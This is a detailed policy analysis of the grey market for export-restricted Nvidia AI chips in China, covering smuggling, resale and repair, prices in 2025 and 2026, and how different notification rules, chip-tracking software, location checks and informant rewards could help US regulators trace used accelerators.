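In April 2025 the US government restricted exports of the H20, a weaker accelerator that Nvidia had designed for China to satisfy earlier export rules. On 24 July the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of more powerful, banned Nvidia chips had entered China in the three months after the restriction. Singh's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* (2025), a Reuters summary, lists the newspaper's evidence as sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals. Reuters could not verify the report, but contracts and filings are better evidence than the dealers' price quotes that most accounts of this trade rely on.

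The sellers were distributors in Guangdong, Zhejiang and Anhui provinces. They sold H100s, H200s and especially B200s, the Blackwell chips that came before the B300, to companies that equip data centers for Chinese AI developers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* gives the price of a rack with eight B200s as 3 to 3.5 million yuan ($420,000 to $490,000), about 50% above the US price.

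One distributor, Gate of the Era, sold several hundred B200 racks for almost $400 million. At the middle of the price range, that amount would buy about 880 racks, which is consistent with the reported "several hundred". At the same price, the full $1 billion would buy about 2,200 racks containing 17,600 GPUs. The actual sales included cheaper chips, so the number of GPUs may have been higher.

According to DIGITIMES's *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels*, these distributors delivered complete racks with software installed and offered testing and after-sales support. They advertised on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and on the social network Xiaohongshu. Some promised B300s before Nvidia had begun to ship them. Because the B200 was so recent, nearly all of this hardware must have been new, although it had probably changed hands several times on its way to China.

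### Retired servers and idle gaming cards

A month later, after Chinese regulators had raised security concerns about the H20 and effectively banned companies from buying it, the Taiwanese trade newspaper DIGITIMES published *China reportedly turning to second-hand Nvidia A100, H100 GPUs after H20 ban*. The article cites industry sources who described a surge of second-hand AI training systems from overseas, including large volumes of retired high-end equipment.

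Dealers stripped these systems and rebuilt them into cheaper servers for inference (running finished AI models), according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown*. Inference needs less computing power than training but still needs memory. An A100 has up to 80 gigabytes of fast memory and runs Nvidia's standard software, so developers can use it without rewriting their programs. The H20 performed three to nearly seven times worse than an H100 on AI work.

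This report is the most relevant to the trade in retired servers because it suggests that some machines from American or European data centers end up in China. It is also the vaguest of the 2025 reports, since it relies on unnamed sources and gives no prices, quantities or countries of origin. Nobody has publicly traced one of these servers back to the company that retired it.

In April 2025, Liang and Chen's *China's AI data centers resort to reselling graphics cards* described Chinese data-center operators selling gaming cards they had bought for AI work. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs* reports that they dismantled and refurbished the cards, then sold them as new for 20,000 to 40,000 yuan ($2,735 to $5,470) each. Operators needed to use more than 70% to 75% of their capacity to make a profit, but activation rates were below 20%. Recovering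 the cards' cost through rentals would have taken three to five years, and the operators had bank loans to repay.

TechRadar raises another possibility, that the operators were clearing space for newer hardware. Both explanations could be true, and the timing gives the second some support, since distributors began selling B200s to data center suppliers in May.

The RTX 4090D is a version of the RTX 4090 that Nvidia slowed for the Chinese market. Its TPP is about 4,700, just under the export threshold of 4,800, so Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence. Nvidia made both models with 24 gigabytes of memory, but these 4090Ds had 48, so someone had altered them. The 4090D has no American price to compare. The ordinary RTX 4090 had a list price of $1,599, but it has half as much memory as these cards.

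### Repair shops

Nvidia can't legally repair restricted chips in China, and independent workshops have taken over the work. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters investigation, found about a dozen such companies. Two in Shenzhen described their business, mainly in H100s:

- The owners of one had repaired gaming cards for 15 years before they took on AI chips in late 2024. They now repair up to 500 a month, for 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) each. They test them in a room that holds 256 servers.
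- The other used to rent out GPUs. It can repair up to 200 AI chips a month, and charges about 10% of a chip's original price.

Together the two companies can repair 8,400 chips a year. Reuters' sources said a GPU usually runs for two to five years before it needs repair, so that capacity would serve roughly 17,000 to 42,000 GPUs in use. This estimate could be too high, because both companies gave maximums and some of the chips are A100s that arrived lawfully. But about ten other companies do the same work, so the real number may well be larger.

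Repair shops also weaken Nvidia's influence over the trade, because a buyer who can get an H100 fixed in Shenzhen for $2,800 has less reason to worry about going without Nvidia's support. Nvidia told Reuters that using restricted products without approved support is "a nonstarter, both technically and economically".

Repairs can also leave a chip with a different serial number. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes workshops that salvage components from the dead circuit boards of banned GPUs. The serial number that Nvidia's software reports belongs to the board. If a workshop moves a working processor to another board, an investigator who reads the number will find that board's history instead of the processor's.

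### Two governments change their policies

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, according to The Wire China (2026). The Insider's *WP*, a Russian summary of the Washington Post's reporting, reports that early in 2026 the Commerce Department approved the sale of nearly 580,000 Nvidia chips to Chinese companies, including two linked to the army.

The Chinese government then stopped the imports. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* reports that customs officers were told to block H200s at the border, and that months later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed Nvidia had not sold one to a Chinese company. *Чипове на Nvidia за $3 млн. стигат до Китай през подставени фирми*, in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, adds that China barred several Nvidia models in May 2026. In November China halted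 deliveries of 600,000 H200s, which piled up in Hong Kong warehouses.

An H200 has the same TPP as an H100 module, so 600,000 of them would have about 200 times the computing power of the 9,600 A100s that Core 4 offered on eBay. If the intended buyers can't import them, the owners may look for other buyers in Hong Kong or abroad. An American licence for one Chinese company doesn't cover a sale to a different one, so a notice from whoever holds the H200s would be more useful to BIS than almost any other notice from the region.

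Smuggling also became harder. Washington stepped up enforcement at the end of 2025, and Taiwan and Malaysia opened investigations that closed off some of the usual routes. The November 2026 rule and Nvidia's halt to shipments then cut the supply through Southeast Asia.

### Prices since 2025

| Date | Server with eight GPUs | Price in China, in yuan | Original report | Relayed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
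| July 2025 | B200 | 3–3.5 million | Financial Times | Tom's Hardware |
| Late 2025 | B300 | about 4 million | Reuters | Freedom Bunker |
| April 2026 | B300 | about 7 million | Reuters | Freedom Bunker |
| June 2026 | B300 | more than 8 million | Financial Times | Tom's Hardware |
| November 2026 | B300 | about 20 million | Washington Post | The Insider |
| Early December 2026 | B300 | about 22 million | South China Morning Post | Freedom Bunker |

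Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026) is a reposted commentary, but its price history matches other accounts where they overlap. TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026) also puts the price at 4 million yuan six months before June 2026.

The size of the premium depends on which American price is used. The South China Morning Post compared 22 million yuan, about $3 million, with US listings of $770,000 to $1.2 million, which makes the Chinese price 2.5 to 4 times the US price. The Washington Post used a US price of $500,000 to $600,000, estimated by Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, and found the Chinese price to be five to six times as high. Hashrate Index's median asking price is closer to Chan's estimate. Either way, the premium is far larger than in 2025, when it was about 50%.

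Old chips have become more expensive too. The Financial Times found that the price of an A100 server in China rose from about 200,000 yuan ($29,000 at seven yuan to the dollar) in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 yuan ($86,000) by June 2026. Core 4's asking price came to about $50,000 per A100 server. A smuggler who paid that price would probably have lost money in late 2025, but could have made a gross profit of about $36,000 by the following June. This margin is only a rough guide, because it assumes that the Chinese servers also had eight GPUs each and compares asking prices from different months.

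In December a Shenzhen reseller told the South China Morning Post that B300 servers had long been out of stock for both sale and rent, and that the H200, H100 and A100 were the best he could offer. Used accelerators matter more to Chinese buyers when new ones are scarce, so American owners of old A100s will probably receive more offers.

### Who sells, and what reporters have seen

The high prices attracted newcomers. UDN's *美打擊晶片走私導致價格飆漲 輝達設備在中國喊價300萬美元*, a Taiwanese report citing the Chinese business magazine Caijing, says that gold traders, former bitcoin miners and beauty-salon owners have entered the business. One broker flew from Nanjing to Shenzhen after hearing of B300s for sale. He found 40 to 50 people waiting in a building's lobby, and everyone he asked was another middleman.

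Dealers advertise as openly as they did in 2025. On Douyin, an account called "Compute Sisters" showed two young women with what they said was a B300 server. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* reports that the New York Post could not verify such offers, and that people in the trade warned of middlemen and scammers. A source in Shenzhen's technology industry told the Post that anyone claiming on the messaging service WeChat to have stock is only a middleman.

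Washington Post reporters visited sellers in Shenzhen's Huaqiangbei electronics market. They saw RTX 5090 gaming cards and RTX PRO 6000 workstation cards but could not confirm that any B300 servers were there, according to Dir.bg's *Американските санкции не спират търговията с чипове на Nvidia в Китай*. Dealers keep their goods in warehouses in Shenzhen and Hong Kong and show them only to buyers who have paid in advance, according to The Insider.

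A price of $3 million is good evidence that B300s are scarce in China but little evidence of how many are sold. The dealer Wu, who quoted the Washington Post about $3 million, said the price had been $2 million two months earlier. He expected further American restrictions to raise it until demand collapsed, which would hurt his business.

Purchases by public institutions leave firmer evidence. In 2025, Reuters reported on tenders that included banned Nvidia chips for the Chinese government and military. DW's *北航、哈工大等近期入手搭载敏感、高端AI芯片的超微服务器* (2026) reports that Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology had recently obtained Super Micro servers with A100s.

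### Lawful in China, controlled by the United States

When a distributor in Guangdong sells a B200 server to a data center in Zhejiang, the sale is an in-country transfer under US law and needs a licence, which BIS would presumably refuse. The EAR's ban on knowingly dealing in illegally exported goods also covers repairs, so a Shenzhen workshop breaks US law if it fixes an H100 it knows was smuggled.

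Chinese law has no equivalent prohibition. Reuters reported in July 2025 that buying, selling and repairing Nvidia GPUs was not illegal in China. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reported that anyone could trade the chips after paying the proper taxes. DIGITIMES reported that importers also had to clear them through customs. Since the import bans of 2026, a dealer who brings in a barred model may be evading Chinese customs as well as American controls. However, The Insider reported in November 2026 that Chinese law did not ban the sale of Blackwell chips.

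Several things keep BIS from enforcing its side of the law:

- Most of these dealers have no American property, and the Entity List would only cut them off from suppliers who already refuse to sell to them.
- American officials can inspect a warehouse in China only with the Chinese government's cooperation.
- China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval. A notice to BIS might count as such data.
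- A truthful notice would usually be a confession, and dealers like Wu don't know enough about their chips' origin to write a complete one.

Chris McGuire, who helped write chip export rules at the White House, said Washington has no grasp of these deals, according to UDN.

### Which chips a registry could recognise

Some of the accelerators that Chinese dealers sell entered China lawfully. If one later turned up in another country, how it had entered China would determine what someone could learn from a registry of serial numbers.

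| How it entered China | Models | What a registry could show |
|---|---|---|
| Before the controls applied | A100 until September 2022; A800 and H800, Nvidia's modified versions for China, until October 2023; H20 until April 2025 | the first Chinese buyer, if Nvidia or the server maker supplied its old sales records |
| Under a US licence | H20 from mid-2025; H200, if China admits it | the licensed buyer, if the licence required serial numbers |
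| Unlawfully | H100, B200 and B300; A100 after September 2022; smuggled H200 | the last owner who filed a notice, normally outside China |
| Never controlled | RTX 4090D | nothing |

Almost any H100 in China arrived unlawfully, because the United States banned its sale there before Nvidia had launched it. An A100 could have arrived lawfully or unlawfully, since Nvidia had sold them in China for more than two years before the ban. The A100s at Beihang and Harbin could be old stock from 2021 or could have come through a smuggler in 2025. Nvidia's or Super Micro's sales records could show which, if they link each serial number to a first customer. A registry that started empty in 2027 could not, because it would have no record of those first sales.

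Reselling a GPU in China can violate US rules even if the GPU entered the country lawfully. Both universities have been on the Entity List since at least 2020, so a Chinese dealer needed a licence to sell them an A100, regardless of when it had arrived in China.

Stolen chips are easier to recognise because the victim wants them back and usually has the serial numbers. 24 Chasa reports that cargo thefts in California rose 29% in 2026 to $356 million, and cites the New York Post's view that AI hardware accounts for most of the increase. Some thieves pose as truck drivers and collect servers from warehouses. The Post calls China the most likely destination but does not trace any stolen servers there.

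### Chips that leave China again

Chinese dealers also sell to other countries under American restrictions. One told the Washington Post that he had Russian and Iranian customers. TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* summarises research by the data company WireScreen on Foshan Runli Technology, which advertises to Russians on Telegram. On 12 October 2026 Runli offered 80 B300 servers, or 640 GPUs, that it said were in Malaysia and could be shipped to Russia through Hong Kong. WireScreen found records of Runli shipping semiconductors and servers to Russian companies, but could not confirm that any contained restricted Nvidia chips.

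A serial number helps only if somebody reads and reports it, which is unlikely in a Russian data center. A European dealer testing a used server, an inspector in Malaysia, or Nvidia handling a warranty claim from a customer outside China is more likely to do so. In each case, a registry could show that the chip's last known owner was, for example, a trading firm in California that had reported selling it to Kuala Lumpur. It would not show which Chinese dealers had owned the chip in between.

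### The Chinese trade under each rule

The table shows who would owe a notice, assuming that the rule uses the 4,800 TPP threshold.

| Transfer | Export-only | Dealer-only | Every-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese distributor sells a B200 server to a data center in China | distributor's sale | distributor's sale | distributor's sale |
| Chinese data center sells idle A100s to a Chinese dealer | data center's sale | dealer's purchase, in the stricter version | data center's sale |
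| Chinese data center sells idle RTX 4090Ds | no notice | no notice | no notice |
| Workshop repairs an H100 and returns it to its owner | no notice | no notice | no notice |
| US cloud company sells retired A100s to a US dealer, who sells them to a US trading firm | no notice | dealer's sale, and its purchase in the stricter version | both sales |
| The trading firm ships them to Hong Kong | trading firm's export | trading firm's sale | trading firm's sale |
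| Runli ships B300s from Malaysia to Russia | Runli's reexport | Runli's sale | Runli's sale |

BIS should expect to receive almost none of the notices that Chinese companies would owe. The export-only rule's coverage of resale abroad would therefore have almost no practical effect in China, but it would have some value in Malaysia and Singapore, where governments sometimes cooperate with American investigators.

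Notices are most likely to help if sellers file them before the chips reach China. If DIGITIMES is right about retired servers from overseas, many of those servers first passed through a dealer who was easy to find. As in the Earthmade case, an export-only rule would leave BIS relying on the trading firm that shipped the servers to give notice. A dealer-only rule would add a notice from that firm's supplier, usually weeks before the shipment.

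A rule covering every transfer would also apply to the original cloud company and any owner who sold directly to the trading firm. A100 servers sell in China for up to $86,000, so such direct offers are probably becoming more common, and a small American owner has less experience than a dealer in recognising a suspicious buyer.

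## Which sellers each kind of rule would reach

A government can easily find an American reseller, but a dealer in Shenzhen could ignore all three forms of the rule. In the table, "reached" means the seller owes a notice and BIS could reasonably expect an honest one. "On paper only" means the seller owes a notice but probably wouldn't file an honest one. "Not reached" means the seller owes no notice. The dealer-only column assumes that dealers report only their sales.

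| Seller | Export-only | Dealer-only | Every-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US disposal firm or reseller, selling to a US buyer | not reached: the chips stay in the country | reached: it keeps invoices, and BIS can visit | reached: it keeps invoices, and BIS can visit |
| US cloud company or miner, selling old chips to a US buyer | not reached: the chips stay in the country | not reached: selling hardware isn't its business | reached: it has an inventory and staff who can file |
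| Broker that only introduces buyers to sellers | not reached: it never owns the chips | not reached: it never owns the chips | not reached, though the seller must report |
| Data center operator abroad, selling surplus chips there | reached if it wants more American chips, otherwise on paper only | not reached: it isn't a dealer | reached if it wants more American chips, otherwise on paper only |
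| Bankrupt US company, selling to a US buyer with court approval | not reached: the chips stay in the country | not reached: it isn't a dealer | reached: an officer or trustee can file, and the court can insist |
| US startup that winds down privately | not reached: the chips stay in the country | not reached: it isn't a dealer | on paper only: soon nobody is left to file or to fine |
| US individual, selling a card or board to another | not reached: the chips stay in the country | not reached: the seller isn't a dealer | on paper only: most sellers would never hear of the duty |
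| US trading firm that smuggles | on paper only: it would probably lie about the buyer | on paper only, but its supplier is reached | on paper only, but its supplier is reached |
| Dealer in China | on paper only: BIS can't inspect or fine it | on paper only: BIS can't inspect or fine it | on paper only: BIS can't inspect or fine it |

If dealers also had to report what they buy, their notices would name any cloud company, bankrupt company, startup or individual that sold to them.

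### Four things that decide the result

The entries depend on whether the seller is a dealer, where the chip is, whether the seller wants to comply, and whether anyone else holds a record to check against.

Being a dealer matters because it makes a company easier to find, but some dealers are easier to find than others. Avellar and Grunewald name TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics as the main distributors of Nvidia's chips, and describe the resellers below them as many small firms around the world. BIS could explain a dealer-only rule to the distributors in a few meetings, but it would have to spend most of its effort on the small firms, because most used accelerators pass through them.

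The chip's location determines whether an export-only rule applies and how much BIS can do about a missing notice. BIS can fine a foreign company on its own authority through a civil penalty. The Justice Department can put the owner on trial only if it indicts him and gets another country to hand him over. American officials usually need the local government's help to read the company's files or visit its warehouse. An export-only rule therefore relies heavily on the companies that BIS is least able to check.

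Sellers' willingness to comply depends mostly on what they stand to lose, such as access to Nvidia's next generation of chips. Manufacturers are usually willing to obey the law, but current law requires little of them after the first sale. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server makers aren't liable for what later owners do with a chip unless the companies know that the reseller intends to divert it.

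A second record matters most when the seller lies. A trading firm can invent a customer in Kuala Lumpur, but it can't easily change its supplier's notice that it bought 216 H100s. The supplier's record often won't exist, or won't reach BIS, unless a rule requires it. BIS can ask an exporter for its invoices and shipping papers, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that the EAR's record-keeping duties don't include inventory logs, so a company that has exported or received chips needn't keep a running list of the ones it still has.

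### A worked example

The following sellers are invented, though their quantities resemble those in the real cases:

- a US reseller with 9,600 A100s
- an overseas data center operator with 2,000 B300s
- an insolvent US startup with 512 H100 modules
- fifty individuals in the United States with eight A100s each

Together these 53 sellers have 12,512 chips. Suppose each sells all its chips to a buyer in its own country, none of the buyers is a dealer, and everyone who owes a notice files it.

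A dealer-only rule would produce one notice, from the reseller, which has 9,600 of the 12,512 chips (77%). An export-only rule would also produce one notice, from the overseas operator, which has 16%. The dealer-only rule would cover almost five times as many chips as the export-only rule. An every-transfer rule would produce 53 notices and cover all the chips.

The result reverses if total processing performance (TPP) is the measure:

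| Seller | Chips | Share of chips | TPP per chip | Total TPP | Share of TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reseller, A100 | 9,600 | 77% | 4,992 | 47.9 million | 28% |
| Overseas operator, B300 | 2,000 | 16% | 56,000 | 112.0 million | 66% |
| Insolvent US startup, H100 | 512 | 4% | 15,832 | 8.1 million | 5% |
| Fifty US individuals, A100 | 400 | 3% | 4,992 | 2.0 million | 1% |
| Total | 12,512 | 100% | | 170.0 million | 100% |

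The shares change because one B300 has about as much TPP as 11 A100s. The operator's 2,000 chips have the TPP of about 22,400 A100s, more than twice the reseller's stock. The dealer-only rule now covers 28% of the total and the export-only rule 66%.

The B300's figure is based on the assumption that its advertised speed doesn't depend on skipping zeros. If it does, the chip's TPP would be half as high, the operator's share would fall to 49%, and the reseller's would rise to 42%. The export-only rule would still come out narrowly ahead.

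The groups' shares are nearly the same whether measured by price or by TPP. At the asking prices for new B300 servers, Core 4's cluster, used H100 servers and single A100 baseboards, the four groups' chips would be worth about $136 million, $60 million, $11 million and $0.7 million, respectively. The operator would have 66% of the value and the reseller 29%. Buyers evidently pay roughly in proportion to computing power, and smugglers presumably do too.

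The better measure depends on the purpose of the rule. TPP is better for judging how much computing power could reach a banned buyer without BIS knowing, while the number of chips is better for judging how often BIS could trace a chip that turns up in the wrong country, because every chip needs its own entry in the record, whether it is an A100 or a B300.

The percentages themselves prove little, since nobody knows how many accelerators each kind of seller really sells. Small changes to the example also move them a long way:

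- If the US reseller sold to a foreign buyer, the export-only rule would cover both large sales, with 93% of the chips and 94% of the TPP.
- If the startup sold to a dealer and dealers had to report purchases, the dealer-only rule would cover 81% of the chips and 33% of the TPP.
- If the reseller had 9,600 H100 modules, as a large dealer might in a few years, the dealer-only rule would cover 55% of the TPP and the export-only rule 41%.

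The last of these changes is likely. Dealers handle each generation of chips some years after cloud companies first install it, so a dealer-only rule looks weak when the TPP of the chips it covers is compared with that of new chips.

The assumption that everyone complies favours the export-only rule, because that rule's whole result depends on one foreign company. If the operator is less than about 43% as likely to file as the reseller, the dealer-only rule can be expected to cover more TPP. BIS would also learn little new from the operator's notice if the sale already needed a licence, as it would in Malaysia.

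### Objections to an every-transfer rule

A rule covering every transfer would bind many more sellers but cover only a few more chips. In the example, the export-only and dealer-only rules together would cover 93% of the chips with two notices. Covering every transfer would add 51 sellers, who have the other 7% of the chips and 6% of the TPP.

Filling in one form would cost a small seller little. If it took an hour and the seller valued that hour at $50, it would cost about 1% of the price of a $4,500 A100. The larger burdens are finding out that the duty exists, checking a stranger's identity, and risking a fine for an honest mistake. A dealer can spread these over hundreds of sales, but someone selling one card can't.

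A minimum lot size would remove most of this burden. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) recommends exempting small amounts of computing power from regulation. If the rule covered only sales of at least 16 accelerators, three of the 53 sellers would have to report, and their notices would cover 97% of the chips and 99% of the TPP.

A minimum leaves a gap, because one person could buy from all fifty individuals. That buyer would have 400 A100s, equivalent to about 126 H100 modules. This is nearly eight times the level at which monitoring would begin under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, yet no seller would have reported a sale. Requiring a buyer to report once their purchases in a year reached 16 chips would close the gap with one notice instead of fifty, and would also cover purchases from a startup that had since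 dissolved. Sales to fifty different people would still go unreported, but they would not create a cluster.

Small lots can still matter because a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run, as Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. A government that wanted to know where someone could run a dangerous model would have to track sales far below 16 chips. Barnett doubts that governments could contain such a model once it existed, and prefers to stop anyone from training it. A 16-chip minimum does little to hinder preventing training or catching bulk smuggling.

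A full registry would show which hobbyists have valuable hardware at home, how much computing power each company has, and when it is selling. Sastry and colleagues count threats to personal privacy and leaks of commercial and strategic information among the main risks of regulating computing power. They list an international chip registry as one possible policy, but disagree among themselves about which of the listed policies are desirable. The registry would also be useful to thieves, who already steal AI servers from warehouses.

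BIS could reduce the risk by collecting less. A notice might give only the serial numbers and the seller's name, while the seller kept the buyer's name on file and disclosed it if one of the chips was found somewhere it shouldn't be. A stolen copy of the registry would then reveal much less. This works for dealers, who will still have their files next year, but not for private wind-downs, whose files disappear with the company. For those sales, BIS would need the buyer's name at the time of the sale.

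Even if only five of the fifty individuals filed, BIS would still hear about 97% of the chips, provided all other sellers complied. But the other 45 individuals would have broken the law, mostly without knowing it, and BIS would have to either fine them or tolerate the violations. This problem is a stronger reason for a minimum lot size than the missing data.

The overseas operator's compliance matters far more. If it alone failed to file, the share of TPP reported to BIS would fall from 100% to 34%. An every-transfer rule is no better than an export-only rule at making foreign companies report, and BIS would have to enforce it against fifty more sellers.

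Unchecked notices would deter few smugglers. BIS doesn't have the staff to check every notice, but checking a random sample would be enough. Suppose an owner has 500 registered accelerators and has secretly sold 50. If an inspector picks 20 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips, there is about an 88% chance that at least one will be missing.

Avellar and Grunewald describe a way to check chips without a visit. BIS would pick serial numbers from the registry and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. The method needs no special software, so it would work for a six-year-old A100 as well as for a new B300. Staff at these offices would have to recognise replicas and chips labelled with another chip's serial number.

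They argue that this would hardly disrupt data centers, which already replace broken GPUs. They cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing center, where about 0.45% needed replacing each year. At that rate, an owner of 500 chips replaces two or three a year. If BIS asked for only two, it would have about a 19% chance of catching an owner who had sold 50 of them. BIS would therefore have to either disrupt the owner more or accept a weak test of that fleet, though a small chance of a heavy penalty may still deter sellers. Reading 20 serial numbers on site would disrupt the owner less but require BIS to travel there.

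If BIS drew chips at random from the example's registry, about three of every 100 would belong to the fifty private owners. A registry that included individuals would therefore contain many entries that BIS almost never tested.

Barnett considers chips that have already been sold much harder to track than new ones, which come from a few factories. Every used accelerator has already been sold at least once, so a registry that began in 2027 would at first have no records of the A100s and H100s in use. BIS could ask large owners to register their stock once, or add each chip at its next sale. Neither would help with chips that smugglers have already taken abroad. Barnett notes that these often lack the formal records that would let financial investigators trace them.

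### Fleet Intelligence

Some unreported sales could still come to light through Fleet Intelligence, software that Nvidia offers to owners of its accelerators. Nvidia's announcement of the project described it as an optional service that customers install themselves. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that by November 2026, Southeast Asian cloud companies had to join to have official Nvidia partner status, which brings preferred access to scarce chips. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require all neoclouds outside the United States to use the software.

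The owner installs a small program on each server that reports the identity and condition of its GPUs to an online service run by Nvidia. The program can't change the server's settings, and Nvidia has published the code so that customers can see what it collects.

For tracing a sale, the useful part is the inventory report. As Nvidia's *Get inventory report* documents, each server's entry can include:

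- the model, number and serial numbers of its GPUs
- its city, country and approximate coordinates
- the date the owner enrolled it
- the date someone removed it from the service

A server keeps its enrolment date if the owner removes it and enrols it again. Since version 1.7, the owner can also turn on a feature that removes servers after a set time offline and keeps a list of them, according to the release notes for Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*.

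Suppose a neocloud in Thailand sells ten servers without notifying anyone. The servers stop reporting, and the next inventory report lists them as offline or removed. A BIS auditor who compared that report with the notices on file would find 80 GPU serial numbers with a removal date but no notice of sale. The neocloud would have to explain whether it had sold, scrapped or stored them. If the buyer enrolled the servers, the same serial numbers would reappear in another customer's inventory.

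BIS would have to ask for the report. Tom's Hardware reported, before the wider requirement, that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer using the software. The owner can download a copy that Nvidia has digitally signed, so any edits to the list can be detected. A buyer of used servers could also ask the seller for a signed report as evidence of where the machines had been running.

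The signature doesn't prove that the program read the hardware correctly. To check that, the service uses attestation, in which the GPU signs a description of its own state with a key that Nvidia can verify. Nvidia runs this check daily, but only on Blackwell chips such as the B300 and on the newer Vera Rubin generation. For older chips, the report relies on a program running on the owner's machine, which a dishonest owner could tamper with. Honest reports can also contain mistakes. Version 1.3 corrected a fault that gave some Blackwell GB200 chips duplicate serial numbers.

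When the service became generally available, it covered the H100 but not the A100, which was added in version 1.4. Nvidia offers it free to owners of its data-center GPUs, so a second or third owner could presumably join too, but few have a reason to. The requirement doesn't apply to American companies, or to universities and dealers anywhere, and a neocloud that bought its chips second-hand may not depend on Nvidia for anything. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what the penalty will be.

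Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about a sixth of the number of H200s that piled up in Hong Kong warehouses in November. Those H200s would not appear in an inventory while they were in boxes.

### Location checks by signal delay

A location check can show that a chip is near a particular place, using the time its replies take to arrive:

1. A landmark server at a known location sends the chip a random message.
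2. The chip signs the message with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, so that no other machine can answer for it.
3. The landmark server measures the time between sending the message and receiving the reply.
4. It converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond. The signal has to go out and back, so each millisecond of delay allows at most 100 kilometres of distance.

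greatest distance in kilometres = delay in milliseconds × 100

If a server in Singapore gets a reply after 8 milliseconds from a chip that is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur, some 300 kilometres away, the chip must be within 800 kilometres of the server. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A reply after 40 milliseconds wouldn't show where the chip is, since it might be in Shenzhen or on a slow connection in Kuala Lumpur. The test can confirm that a chip is where it should be, but a failed test is only a reason to investigate further.

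Avellar and Grunewald estimate that location checks would cost less than $1 million for the chip's software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. They warn that an owner could distort the timing or take control of a landmark server. They propose placing more landmark servers near high-risk countries and keeping a central registry of where each chip should be. Location checks would therefore work better alongside a notification rule, because without one a lawful sale from Malaysia to Japan would look like a diversion.

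Researchers have built a basic prototype of the check for the H100, and Nvidia's own version will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald mention no version for the A100. The check also cannot find unplugged chips, such as those in transit or in a warehouse.

Measuring signal delay would also miss a large class of unreported sales, because it shows where a chip is but not who has it. A sale between two companies in Kuala Lumpur would go unnoticed. A sale from Virginia to Texas would change the chip's location, but not in a way that matters under export law. Signal delay can therefore help enforce an export-only rule, but it is almost no help in enforcing the domestic part of the other two rules.

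### Rewards for informants

A warehouse worker or a rival broker may know about a sale that no software records. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill by Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, would pay such people to report illegal chip exports to BIS. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, an Indian news report, describes its terms. An informant whose original information led to a successful case would receive 10 to 30% of the fines BIS collected. BIS would have to open a secure website for reports within 120 days of the bill becoming law, and start a formal investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible report. Employers could not dismiss or harass staff who lawfully reported violations.

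The Senate had passed the bill by late May 2026 and sent it to the House. It is unclear whether the House has voted on it since. The bill isn't among the three chip measures that Eastland lists as cleared for the defence package.

If a dealer secretly exported ten used H100 servers worth $160,000 each to China, the maximum civil fine would be $3.2 million, twice the value of the sale, and an informant could receive a reward of between $320,000 and $960,000. That is several years' pay for a warehouse worker, and it would come from the fine rather than BIS's budget.

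Rewards for reporting illegal exports could help with any GPU model, including A100s too old for the technical checks. The reward is a share of the fine collected, so an employee of a startup that has spent all its money has little to gain by reporting it. When one individual sells to another for cash, there may be no one else who knows about the sale. The bill rewards reports of export violations, so it probably wouldn't cover an unreported sale inside the United States unless Congress wrote the notification duty into export law.

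### Which used chips each method can cover

| Method | A100 | H100 | B300 | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence inventory | yes, since version 1.4 | yes | yes | owners who don't install it, and servers that are off |
| Attestation in Fleet Intelligence | no | no | yes | owners who don't install it, and servers that are off |
| Signal delay with signed replies | no version reported | prototype | planned | chips not yet installed, and sales within one country |
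| Random return requests | yes | yes | yes | chips that aren't in a registry |
| Informant rewards, if the bill becomes law | yes | yes | yes | sales that nobody else knows about, and domestic sales |

The technical checks are strongest for the newest chips and weakest for the A100, the model that dealers and individuals sell most often in the documented cases.

Suppose all 53 sellers in the example ignored an every-transfer rule. BIS would have the best chance of discovering the overseas operator's sale if the operator was a neocloud that had installed its B300s and enrolled them in Fleet Intelligence. If the chips had stayed in their boxes, as many of the surplus B300s apparently did, the software would never have recorded them. The reseller in the United States has no obligation to run Fleet Intelligence, but BIS might learn of its sales from its employees or its customers' invoices. The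 startup's 512 H100s might be on a lender's list or in a court file. Discovering any of the fifty individuals' sales would depend on a buyer reselling a board to somebody who checked the serial number.
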